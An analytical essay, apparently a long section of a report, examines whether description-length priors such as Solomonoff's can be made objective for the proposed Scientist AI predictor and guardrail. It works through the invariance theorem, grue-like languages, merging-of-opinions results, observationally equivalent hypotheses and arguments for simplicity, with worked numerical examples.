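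The standard response is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov found independently in the 1960s. The theorem is that for any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that no hypothesis is more than c bits longer in one than in the other. The proof uses an interpreter for language B written in language A, that is, a program that reads B and carries out its instructions. Putting the interpreter in front of a description in B turns it into a description in A. This adds the interpreter's length, which is the same for every hypothesis.

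The constant limits how much the probabilities from two languages can differ, but the limit is loose. Reversing T and S takes interpreters of only three bits in each direction. A 100-bit interpreter would be very short, since 100 bits store about a dozen characters of ordinary text. Yet with interpreters of that size, the probabilities two languages assign to a single hypothesis could still differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The odds between two hypotheses could differ by up to the square of that, because switching languages can lengthen one hypothesis's description by 100 bits and shorten the other's by 100.

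How much more probable the prior makes one model than another depends on the difference between their lengths, not the ratio. If two causal models take 1,000,012 and 1,000,015 bits, they are almost the same length, but the shorter one is eight times as probable. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) mentions a common gloss on the theorem, that the simplicity of sufficiently complex things is "roughly the same" on any machine, which is true of their lengths but not of their probabilities.

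### Grue, fairies and the search for a natural language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of this dependence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue implies that those first examined after the date will be blue, which seems absurd. Defining "grue" in English requires mentioning the date, so "all emeralds are green" is the shorter law. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need to mention the date to define "green", so "all emeralds are grue" would be the shorter law in their language.

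*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) restates the problem for computers. On a "natural" universal machine, a string of zeros has a shorter program than a string that starts with zeros and switches to ones, while on a "gruesome" machine the switching string has the shorter program. Someone who has seen only zeros and uses the gruesome machine should expect ones, and nothing in Solomonoff's theory explains why the natural machine is the better choice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff's approach, concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation, and that researchers have struggled to agree on a formal definition of a natural machine.

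Picking the simplest machine doesn't remove the dependence on language, because the machine's simplicity has to be measured in some language. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried letting all universal computers imitate one another at random. If gruesome computers are hard for other computers to imitate, they should come up less often in the long run. Stable long-run frequencies would give each computer a weight that didn't depend on where the process started. Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal computers. Relabelling a computer's outputs yields another computer with an equal claim to be natural, and the relabelling can be repeated endlessly. He concluded that other attempts to remove the dependence would also fail, although restricting the set of computers can remove some of it.

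*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical device that could compute it. That would be objective, but finding the smallest device requires knowing the laws of physics, which the prior is supposed to help discover. The same paper reports that Solomonoff once found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He had come to see dependence on a machine as desirable because the choice of machine can encode what one already knows. This position is coherent, but it gives up the idea that the prior comes before all opinion.

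In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show how badly a universal prior can mislead an agent. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. An unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make the prior give high probability to a world in which any departure from a certain routine, such as doing nothing, leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings in some reward, the agent sticks to it, so it never discovers that this belief is false.

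The trap doesn't transfer directly to a predictor. Scientist AI's dataset is fixed before training, so the Predictor can't avoid evidence, and a hypothesis that predicts the records badly loses weight. But universality still doesn't guarantee a sensible prior, because the rigged machine can run every program that a normal one can. Where the records give T and S equal likelihoods, they can't change the relative weights the prior assigns them, so the Predictor has the same problem as the agent. A guardrail could also recreate part of the trap. If the prior makes a harmless experiment look dangerous and the guardrail blocks it, the next dataset will lack the result that would have corrected the estimate.

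Alexander Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, considers the choice of language the big problem for priors of this kind. Ideally the language would "cut nature exactly at the joints", with short words for the categories that matter in nature. We don't know that language, and discovering those categories is a large part of what science is for, so requiring us to start from the right ones would mean requiring us to finish that work before we begin it. In a scientific revolution, the new theory is often long and clumsy to state in the old vocabulary, and its supporters have to create a vocabulary in which it is short. A prior tied to the old vocabulary would penalize the theory for its length in that vocabulary.

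Still, Pruss thinks the choice of language has to be constrained, because otherwise someone could choose one in which only fairies have short descriptions. Pruss proposes using a language that suits human beings as communicators, which in practice means something close to ordinary human language. Pruss argues that this would lead to the truth because human nature requires some trust in itself, and a good God who loves the truth would vindicate that trust. Readers who don't believe in such a God are left with the first reason, which better explains why people can't help starting from their own concepts than why those concepts would be accurate.

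### Do the languages people actually use agree?

One practical reply is that no one will program Scientist AI in grue or fairy language, so it only matters whether the sensible candidates agree. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this argument. It holds that people have different vantage points but share a lot of knowledge, so they can agree on a minimal common machine, and that if the other machines of interest have short interpreters on it, the exact choice "matters little".

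The reply works for some comparisons. If the interpreters between all the serious candidate languages are under 1,000 bits, then a hypothesis that is more than 2,000 bits shorter than its rival in one of these languages is shorter in all of them. The gap is far larger than that when Newton's laws are compared with a long table of planetary positions, or ordinary accounts of chemistry with a conspiracy that needs a separate excuse for every experiment.

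T and S are a harder test. The table below gives the two slogans in three human languages, with each character counted as eight bits, which is how computers commonly store plain text.

| Language | T | S | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "Reports track the facts" (23 characters) | "Reports copy one another" (24) | 256 to 1 for T |
| German | "Berichte folgen den Fakten" (26) | "Berichte kopieren einander" (26) | even |
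| French | "Les rapports suivent les faits" (30) | "Les rapports se copient" (23) | 7 × 10^16 to 1 for S |

Changing "track" to "follow" makes the English slogans equally long too, and wipes out the 256-to-1 advantage.

A defender of the reply can fairly object that this test is crude, since no one would build a serious prior by counting letters at eight bits apiece, and a slogan is not a causal model. A good compression scheme needs perhaps one bit per character, going by Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English. At that rate the odds shrink to 2 to 1 for T in English and 128 to 1 for S in French, and stay even in German. T's posterior would be 67% in English, 50% in German and 0.8% in French. The disagreement is much smaller, but still large enough to change what a guardrail does. Writing out complete causal models would give the differences between languages more chances to cancel out,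 but also more chances to add up.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests a better remedy, which is to give every machine the same large body of existing knowledge before it starts. A machine given all of science can probably express both "track" and "copy" efficiently, whatever its original vocabulary. Description lengths should then differ less between languages for anything the shared knowledge bears on. The remedy is unreliable for a question like T versus S if that knowledge fits both equally well.

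Ozelim and Zenil's results suggest that working systems don't converge on any one prior of this kind by themselves. They gave current language models puzzles generated by programs for their five-instruction machine, and the models answered up to 92% of them correctly. But of the 46 model set-ups whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the machine's exact posterior than a predictor that chooses every symbol at random. That random predictor is also a description-length prior, for a machine that can print but can't loop. The models aren't necessarily wrong, since they weren't given any information about the machine or its prior. They can find the right answer to a puzzle while spreading the remaining probability very differently from the machine's prior.

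So "nearly agree" has to mean agreement to within a bit or two on rival explanations of the same records. A one-bit difference turns an even split into 67% against 33%, and a seven-bit difference turns it into 99% against 1%. No one seems to have measured whether realistic languages agree that closely on realistic causal models.

### English as the reference language

The 2026 paper includes natural language among the ways to write a hypothesis, and Pruss recommends something similar, which raises the question of what a prior over English descriptions would favour.

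People have words for what they often need to talk about, and common words, such as "harm", "poison", "theft" and "blame", tend to be short. "Poison" groups thousands of chemically unrelated substances by their effect on living things, so it would take a very long description in a language made only of atoms and bonds. A causal model in which a single variable, harm, explains many different events therefore has a much shorter description in English than in the language of chemistry.

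An English prior reliably gives hypotheses about harm, intention and responsibility higher probability than hypotheses about things that people rarely discuss, because English describes them more briefly. This doesn't necessarily make harm itself more probable, since a short word for harm shortens both the claim that something causes harm and, by nearly as much, its denial. Which of the two is favored depends on details that no one designed: "harmful" is one letter shorter than "harmless" but three letters longer than "safe". Favoring hypotheses about harm, intention and responsibility may be useful in a system whose guardrail constantly has to reason about harm, but it is also a substantive assumption about which concepts explain the world, and it came from the history of a language community.

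English also favours theories that already have names. Bengio noted in 2024 that the description of a known theory could be very short, because it could point to an encyclopedia entry or a published paper, while a new theory would have to be spelled out. In an encyclopedia of seven million articles, an entry number takes about 23 bits. Bengio counted this as an advantage, since it makes the system less likely to overlook an explanation that humans have already thought of. But every theory with an entry benefits, including Ptolemy's astronomy and astrology, so the system must rely on the data to tell these theories apart. Theories that no one has written down yet are at a disadvantage, much as in Pruss's example of scientific revolutions. The prior would also change whenever the encyclopedia changed.

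When hypotheses are written in English, the prior also depends on who reads them, because a sentence, unlike a program, doesn't determine its own predictions. "A fairy did it" is only 14 characters long, and how well it fits the data depends entirely on what the reader thinks fairies do. If the reader is a trained network, the reference language is English plus that network, and two networks that interpret the same sentence differently give two different priors. The character count leaves out the network's knowledge, so a description can look short because the reader supplies most of the explanation.

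This complicates an argument from the first section. Bengio and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to discourage the network from treating "X is true" as meaning "educated people would agree that X". A network that misunderstands "X is true" still uses the same three words, so it doesn't matter that the second phrase is longer in English. Any penalty has to come from the mechanisms that connect those words to measurements and to what people say. Its size depends on how many bits it takes to describe a mechanism about the world in the reference language, compared with one about people's opinions.

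## Does more data make the choice of prior harmless?

One reply to the problem of choosing a language is that a prior is only a starting point. Scientist AI would learn from an enormous dataset, and enough evidence should lead people with different priors to agree. Two theorems make this reply precise and support it for anything the data eventually reveal.

### At most L bits, however long the data

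Consider a predictor that averages over many hypotheses. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of observations x is a mixture:

M(x) = the sum of w_i × P_i(x) over all hypotheses i,

where w_i is the prior probability of hypothesis i and P_i(x) is its likelihood. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If the true hypothesis μ has a prior probability of 2^(-L), then

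M(x) ≥ 2^(-L) × μ(x).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides, in base 2, gives

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + L.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the earlier ones, so its negative logarithm is the total log penalty for predicting them one at a time. The mixture's total penalty is therefore at most L bits more than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, however long the sequence is. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, the expected extra penalty per observation must then shrink to zero.

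The derivation does not require μ to be true. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) therefore states the bound for Solomonoff's prior against any rival program, where L is the length of that program on the chosen machine.

The same argument applies when comparing two languages. Suppose that switching languages changes the prior probability of any hypothesis by at most 100 bits. Every term in one mixture is then at least 2^(-100) times the matching term in the other, so the two total penalties can't differ by more than 100 bits on any data. Over a billion observations, that averages at most 0.0000001 bits per observation, compared with a penalty of one bit per toss for predicting a fair coin.

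*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives an inequality that converts the bound on log penalties into a bound on squared errors, which lets us limit the number of bad forecasts. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected squared errors add up to at most L × ln 2, where L is the hypothesis's length in bits. For 1,000 bits, that is 693. With yes/no observations, a probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the sum (0.01 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no"), so the predictor should make at most about 35,000 errors of that size, however many forecasts it makes. In a language that takes 1,100 bits to express the true hypothesis, the limit is about 38,000, which is a negligible difference over a billion forecasts.

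A small total difference in log loss can still include a few large failures. Giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens adds about 20 bits of loss. A 100-bit difference could therefore come from five disasters that were one-in-a-million events under one prior and nearly certain under the other.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of data. Each starts with a probability for every event the stream could contain, and they agree on which events have probability zero. Under these conditions, each should be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event goes to zero as the data accumulate. This includes events that depend on the whole future of the stream, not just the next observation.

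QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates a sceptic who initially gives a coin an 11% chance of landing heads and an optimist who gives it 89%. The coin's true chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, such as one involving the long-run share of heads, has fallen more slowly, from 99 percentage points to 23.

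Merging holds even for claims that no finite dataset could verify. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a mixture gives the true distribution positive weight, its probability for this hypothesis converges to the probability that someone who knew the true distribution would assign.

Two people's opinions may never merge if they disagree about what is possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both regard every finite run of tosses as possible, but they disagree about whether the long-run share of heads can be 50%. Their opinions will never merge, because each will attribute any run that doesn't fit their view to luck. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about what is possible is essentially necessary for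 merging.

Scientist AI's prior should pass this test because it must give every causal model a probability above zero. If two priors give positive probability to every model on the same list, an event has probability zero under either prior only when every model on the list gives it probability zero. The two priors therefore agree on which events are possible, even if they use very different description lengths for the models.

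However, two people can converge on the same mistake. The 2026 paper therefore also requires realizability, meaning that at least one causal model on the list must be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement with the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. If some program describes the world, a list of all programs includes it.

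### The honest shopkeeper

Both theorems are about the data stream. They promise nothing about a latent fact that leaves no trace in it.

Suppose we have three hypotheses about a shopkeeper: he is honest, he cares only about his reputation, or he is careless. The first two predict that he gives correct change 99% of the time, and the third predicts 90%. In language A, the hypotheses take 10, 13 and 8 bits to write down. In language B, the first two lengths are swapped. We then watch 1,000 transactions, and he gives correct change in 990.

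| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 89% | 2% | 11% |
| Cares only about reputation | 2% | 11% | 20% | 89% |
| Careless | 78% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Odds, honest to reputation | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Next change is correct | 92% | 99% | 92% | 99% |

The data have all but eliminated carelessness, which was at first the most probable explanation in both languages. They haven't changed the odds between honesty and reputation, and a billion more transactions wouldn't either. The probability that carelessness lost was split between honesty and reputation according to their prior odds, which differ between the two languages. As a result, the probability that the shopkeeper is honest used to differ by less than 20 percentage points between the languages and now differs by almost 80. Forecasts of the next transaction were identical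 in both languages throughout, so scoring those forecasts could never tell the languages apart.

Hypotheses like the first two are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probability to everything anyone will observe. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) distinguishes them from hypotheses whose predictions differ slightly, which enough repeated observations can tell apart. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that a Bayesian may still learn something about a quantity that the data can't determine, as the rising probability of honesty illustrates. It also quotes the econometrician Dale Poirier's warning that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantities.

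Data can often turn even a flat prior over infinitely many possibilities into a usable posterior, but *The Bayesian Way* gives an exception. If the data can't determine part of the model, the prior for that part must already be a genuine probability distribution. So the flat prior that Bengio asks for must assign definite probabilities to such latent facts.

We could test the shopkeeper's motive by watching him serve a customer who can't count. If the reputation hypothesis predicts that he would cheat, a few such transactions would settle the matter. Equivalence therefore depends on what data are available. If the dataset contains no such customers, the languages lead to different conclusions about both his motive and what he would do in a new situation, and the latter is the sort of question people would ask Scientist AI.

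### Unreliable sources and endless reports

Exact equivalence becomes common once people are unsure how reliable their sources are. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who see the same endless series of reports about a hidden state but don't know exactly how often the reports are right.

Here is a version of the paper's main example with numbers added. Two economists want to know whether a policy works. The first starts with a probability of 1/3 that it does, and the second starts with 2/3. The first is almost sure that studies reach the right answer about 70% of the time, give or take a percentage point, and the second is almost sure that the figure is about 75%. Each leaves a tiny probability that the studies carry no information.

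Suppose that 70% of a vast number of studies favour the policy. The first economist becomes almost certain that it works. The second expected either 75% (if it works) or 25% (if it doesn't), so takes 70% as a sign that the studies are worthless and stays at 2/3. If 75% of the studies are favourable, the roles reverse. If the share is something else entirely, both keep their priors. Whatever happens, they end up at least 1/3 apart. They do agree about future studies, as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but not about whether the policy works, which is what a government wants to know.

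Before seeing any data, each economist is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other won't. This holds however close their expected accuracy rates are, provided each is confident enough in their own. The paper's general formula shows why. With unlimited data, the odds between two states equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio that compares how strongly the person would expect the observed share of reports under each state. That much data removes sampling error, but the ratio still comes from the person's prior opinions about reliability.

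Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in a standard version of this problem, disagreement persists if beliefs about reliability have thick tails, which leave a fair amount of probability for surprising accuracy rates, but disappears if the tails are as thin as those of a normal distribution. They also find that opinions can converge for a long time and then diverge once the evidence is precise enough for small differences in the priors to matter. So a long period of agreement wouldn't show that the prior had become harmless.

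These results apply fairly directly to Scientist AI, because most of its data would be reports and its prior also covers how reliable their sources are.

### What the 2026 paper asks of the data

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that data will settle every latent fact. They call a variable observable if someone could observe it directly or deduce it from what can be observed. Their examples of unobservable variables include intentions, thoughts and beliefs, and they write that the best we can generally do about these is to infer their probability.

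Their informative-data requirement concerns how much the dataset reveals about the causal model W:

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W) as n grows,

where O stands for the observable variables and I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the limit, then, the dataset has to reveal as much about W as all the observable variables would. It doesn't have to reveal everything about W. If the shopkeeper's transactions are the only observables, language A starts with 0.87 bits of uncertainty about him. Watching him for ever removes 0.76 bits on average, all of it about whether he is careless. That satisfies the requirement in full and leaves his motive where it was.

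The training target, P_n, is a posterior on a finite dataset, so it may remain uncertain. For unobservable facts, the paper's accuracy claim is only that, with enough computation, the Predictor can tell whether P_n lies within a given interval. The statement "P_n gives less than 50% to the shopkeeper being honest" is false for the posterior built in language A and true for the one built in B. Two perfectly trained Predictors would each be right about their own posterior but would give a user opposite answers about the shopkeeper.

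This position is consistent and more careful than hoping that data will wash out the prior, but it does not explain why the posterior on contested claims should be any good. The paper addresses this with Assumption 4.10, factual latent dominance. It assumes that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior probability should typically give latent facts about the world a central explanatory role, rather than just recording who said what. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts generally cause beliefs, which cause assertions, and that one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each context.

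### How much of that argument is data?

A rough calculation shows how data can overwhelm a prior. Suppose 20 sources report on each of 1,000 yes/no claims, and each source matches some hidden answer 90% of the time. A model that treats every report as a separate coin toss needs 20 bits to encode the reports on each claim. A model with one hidden answer per claim needs 1 bit for that answer and about 0.47 bits for each report, or about 10.4 bits in total. Over 1,000 claims, the second model needs about 9,600 fewer bits. This difference is in the likelihood and grows with the data, so it would overwhelm a prior that favoured the first model by 100 bits, or even 1,000. Anyone whose prior allows even a small chance that something connects the reports should conclude that something does.

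The hidden answer in this calculation could be whether the claim is true or whether educated people believe it, because both readings save the same 9,600 bits. The assumption as worded allows the second reading, since it defines factual variables as properties of the world other than communication acts, and what people believe is such a property.

Direct measurements reduce the influence of the prior but don't remove it. Suppose laboratories check 50 of the claims and the hidden answer is right every time. A model in which the reports track the truth predicts this, while a model in which they track unfounded opinion doesn't. But a third model, in which reports track the truth on claims that laboratories check and popular opinion on all the others, fits every record as well as the first. Only its extra clause counts against it. If that clause takes 15 bits, the prior odds against the third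 model are about 33,000 to 1, and more data won't change them.

New measurements leave fewer such rivals. If laboratories check another 50 claims and the reports are right again, any model that predicted errors on those claims loses probability. The remaining rivals predict errors on exactly the claims that no one ever checks. They resemble the grue hypothesis, and most people would readily give them very little weight in physics or chemistry.

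For claims about motives, the exception is much less contrived. People often have reasons to misdescribe their own motives, and they know no one can check. "People report accurately on what others can verify and flatter themselves about the rest" is a short hypothesis and quite possibly true, so a prior that favours short hypotheses doesn't clearly favour believing what people say about their motives.

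Assumption 4.10 therefore rests partly on the data and partly on the prior. The data show that shared causes lie behind what people say, and where measurements exist, they can link those causes to the truth. Extending that link to claims no one can check requires a preference for uniform explanations over ones with exceptions, which is sensible but has to come from the prior, however much data there is.

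Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by inspecting the explanations the system proposes and by comparing its answers to "X is true" with its answers to "someone said X". These tests could catch a network that confuses the two. But a network that distinguishes them might still give X the wrong probability when there is no known answer to check against.

### How large a head start can the data overcome?

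Whether a shorter hypothesis's head start, in bits, matters depends on how quickly the data tell it apart from its rivals. The average evidence per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, so dividing the head start by that figure gives roughly the number of observations needed to cancel it. For a shopkeeper who really gives correct change 99% of the time:

| Rival hypothesis | Evidence per transaction | Transactions needed to cancel 100 bits |
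|---|---|---|
| He gives correct change 90% of the time | 0.10 bits | about 970 |
| He gives correct change 98.9% of the time | 0.00007 bits | about 1.5 million |
| He gives correct change 99% of the time, for a different reason | 0 bits | no number is enough |

The prior hardly matters for the first kind of question, such as tomorrow's weather, the next sentence in a newspaper or the boiling point of a common solvent. The relevant records are plentiful and quickly rule out wrong hypotheses, so two teams with different reference languages could expect nearly the same answers from their Predictors.

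When hypotheses differ only subtly or records are sparse, the prior's influence depends on how much of the data bears on the question. If only five observations do, a billion others don't help much unless a well-tested law connects them to the question. Sensible priors may still lead to noticeably different conclusions, though the differences would shrink if someone collected more relevant data.

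The prior determines the answer when the surviving hypotheses fit all the available records equally well. This happens with many questions about intentions and about claims that no one can check. It also happens with facts that people could observe but haven't, as in the previous section's dispute about the solvent, which one good toxicity test might settle. Some of the guardrail's most important questions are harder to settle by testing. An experiment could show whether a new recipe would yield a deadly toxin, but no responsible laboratory would run it. Established chemistry may answer much of that question. Where it leaves two possibilities open, the guardrail has to rely on the prior odds between them.

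## Is there a reason to prefer simple hypotheses that everyone should accept?

Anyone who prefers the shorter of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well needs an argument that would also persuade someone with a different prior. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several such arguments. Most are sound, but they support something weaker than a description-length prior.

### Why probabilities must eventually fall

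The simplest argument starts from the fact that a prior can't give infinitely many hypotheses the same nonzero probability. At most a thousand can have 0.1% or more, for example. Only finitely many descriptions fit into any given number of bits, so an infinite list must include longer and longer descriptions, and their probabilities must fall towards zero. Every prior over an infinite list of programs favours simplicity in this sense, whether or not its designer wanted that.

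This argument doesn't show that the shorter of two particular hypotheses is more probable. A prior could assign probabilities that rise with length over the first billion hypotheses and start to fall only after that. The argument also works for any other way of listing hypotheses. If we shuffled them at random, their probabilities would still have to fall towards zero along the list, but no one would take that as a reason to believe the hypotheses that came up early.

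The argument doesn't fix the rate of decline either. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, one could use any decreasing function of complexity, and 2 to the power of minus the complexity is only an example. Suppose each extra bit quartered a hypothesis's probability instead of halving it. In the earlier solvent example, the hypothesis that websites report the facts (T) was three bits shorter in language A than the hypothesis that they copy one another (S). The prior would now favor T over S by 64 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, and the probability that the solvent is toxic would rise from 90% to 99%.

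A real system might also cap the length of its descriptions. Its list of hypotheses would then be finite, and it could give them all the same probability.

### The Occam factor

A second argument is that the likelihood already favours simple hypotheses, so the prior doesn't need to. In the number game, a task from psychology, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and has to work out which other numbers belong to the same concept. The Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) favours concepts that contain fewer numbers. If examples are drawn at random from the concept, one with 50 members gives each example a probability of 1/50, and a smaller concept that also contains the examples gives each a higher probability.

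| Concept | Numbers in it | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/2,500 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 1/49 |
| Numbers from 2 to 8 | 7 | 1/49 |
| Only 2 and 8 | 2 | 1/4 |

With equal priors, "powers of two" is favored over "even numbers" by 51 to 1. The physicist David MacKay called the corresponding effect in models with adjustable numbers the Occam factor, which is roughly the share of a model's allowed settings that fit the data. A model that could have fitted almost any data spreads its probability thinly, so it assigns less to the data observed.

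The other rows show why this can't replace a prior. "Only 2 and 8" beats "powers of two" by 12 to 1, although hardly anyone would guess it, so the prior has to count against it. "Powers of two" and "numbers from 2 to 8" tie, so whether 64 or 5 is the better guess for another member depends on the prior. The Occam factor favours specific hypotheses, which needn't be short. "Even numbers" comes last, although it is arguably the simplest idea in the table.

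The Occam factor also depends on a prior over the settings. Suppose the data narrow a physical constant to a range 0.1 wide. A physicist who had allowed it to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 gets an Occam factor of 1/100. With the same theory and data, a physicist who had allowed anything up to 1,000 gets 1/10,000.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a forum essay, builds a more general case on this idea. It gives equal probability to every high-level theory, such as Ptolemaic astronomy, and divides each theory's share among its specific versions, such as particular planetary orbits. If there are two theories, each gets 50%, so a theory with 10 versions gives each version 5%, and a theory with 1,000 gives each 0.05%. Versions of the more complicated theory therefore start with a lower probability, without any direct penalty for complexity. The essay argues that this is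 better than counting bits because we care about how many things exist according to a theory and how uniform its laws are, and the length of its description is only a rough guide to that.

It isn't clear what counts as a high-level theory, as the essay acknowledges. Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could count as two theories, or as two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. The essay tentatively suggests that any reasonable way of distinguishing theories would still constrain our conclusions a lot, but adds "maybe not".

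Latent facts pose a worse problem, because the Occam factor only penalises flexibility that affects the predicted data. Suppose one theory is ordinary physics and another adds between one and a million undetectable fairies. Every version of the fairy theory predicts the same observations as ordinary physics, so the fairy theory as a whole has the same likelihood. If the two theories start at 50% each, they stay there. Any particular number of fairies is very improbable, but the probability that there are fairies remains 50%.

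A commenter on the essay suggested deriving the preference for simplicity from indifference. If all long strings of bits are equally likely, a fraction 2^(-L) of them begin with any given L-bit program, which gives the coin-tossing prior described earlier. But the strings are programs in some language, and the essayist sees no reason to be indifferent between strings in that particular language.

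### Guarantees that hold for other priors too

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior often cite its convergence guarantee, which is a fixed limit on its total extra log penalty. Sterkenburg has objected since 2016 that this guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity, because any prior that gives the true hypothesis positive weight has such a limit.

Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights, which strengthens the objection. The priors that such machines produce when fed random programs are exactly those that result from averaging Solomonoff's full class of hypotheses with computable positive weights. The prior that ranks a billion hypotheses in reverse order of length can therefore have the full guarantee, and on some machine it favours short programs. Sterkenburg concludes that universal prediction works because no computable hypothesis gets zero weight, and that it is unclear what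 Occam's razor adds.

Telling designers to treat Solomonoff's prior as an ideal to approximate doesn't rule out any prediction method they could build. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that different computable approximations don't always converge to the same predictions. So a defender can't appeal to approximations to answer the complaint that the prior is uncomputable and also appeal to convergence to answer the complaint that it depends on a language.

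Learning theory offers another guarantee, which does bear on finite data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give this version of it:

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, n is the number of labelled examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 20,000 examples and δ at 1%, a hypothesis with a prior of 2^(-100) should have an error rate on new cases at most 4.3 percentage points above its rate on the examples. For a prior of 2^(-1,000), the margin is 13.2 points. If prior probability falls with length, we can trust a short hypothesis's error rate on the examples more than a long one's.

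However, the bound holds for any prior fixed before the examples come in. Someone who gave 2^(-100) to a grue-like hypothesis gets the same 4.3-point margin for it. The margin is narrow because the hypothesis was singled out in advance, and preferring short descriptions is one of many ways to do that. The bound also requires labelled examples from the same source as the new cases, and latent facts that no one can check don't come with labels.

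### The track record of simplicity

Even if no proof favours simple hypotheses, experience might give us a reason to prefer them. But the "no free lunch" theorems seem to show that experience can't give us a reason to prefer any method of learning over another. Suppose an unknown rule takes three yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. There are eight possible combinations of inputs and 256 possible rules. After we see the answers for seven combinations, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, every method of guessing the last answer would be right half the time.

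The theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this is far from true of the real world. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but they used small trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets, including standard image collections, to well below the size that random labels would need. They also arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as if the numbers were pixels, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, and a preference for simple functions accounted for almost all of their guaranteed performance.

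Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas containing only the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probability than smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters were far more likely to produce repetitive binary strings than irregular ones.

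In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) examined this preference as a Bayesian prior. They studied networks that compute yes/no rules like those in the three-input example. With seven inputs, there are 2^128 such rules. To estimate how probable each rule is before training, they repeatedly gave a network random settings and recorded which rule it computed. These probabilities roughly followed 2 to the power of minus the rule's complexity, as measured by a standard compression method. They could also change the prior by moving the networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, in which small differences in the input grow from layer to layer. By combining each prior with an estimate of how well the rules fit the data, they accurately predicted which rules the trained networks would learn.

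Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules, and the preference they found halves the probability of each one, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. A prior like this doesn't favour a simple world over a complex one overall. It gives 100-bit rules as much total probability as 20-bit rules, but divides that total among about 2^80 times as many rules.

These results are good evidence that a broad preference for regularity suits the data people collect, but much weaker evidence for any particular measure of simplicity. Most people would call 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on a simple sequence, for example, but no formula in Goldblum and colleagues' language can continue it indefinitely, because the language has no exponents. Sterkenburg, discussing Mingard and colleagues' work, makes the general point that any predictor favours short descriptions in some code. Finding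 that networks favour whatever one compression method can shorten is therefore a useful start, but it does not link networks to a uniquely correct prior.

Other results suggest the preference should be milder than 2^(-L). *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies processes less powerful than a universal computer, many of which produce some simple patterns only rarely. With one such machine, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time when outputs were sampled uniformly. The paper concludes that preferring simpler hypotheses is still justified in such settings, but less strongly. If the parts of the world that matter for a question work like these machines, a prior that treats a ten-bit difference as odds of 1,024 to 1 is overconfident.

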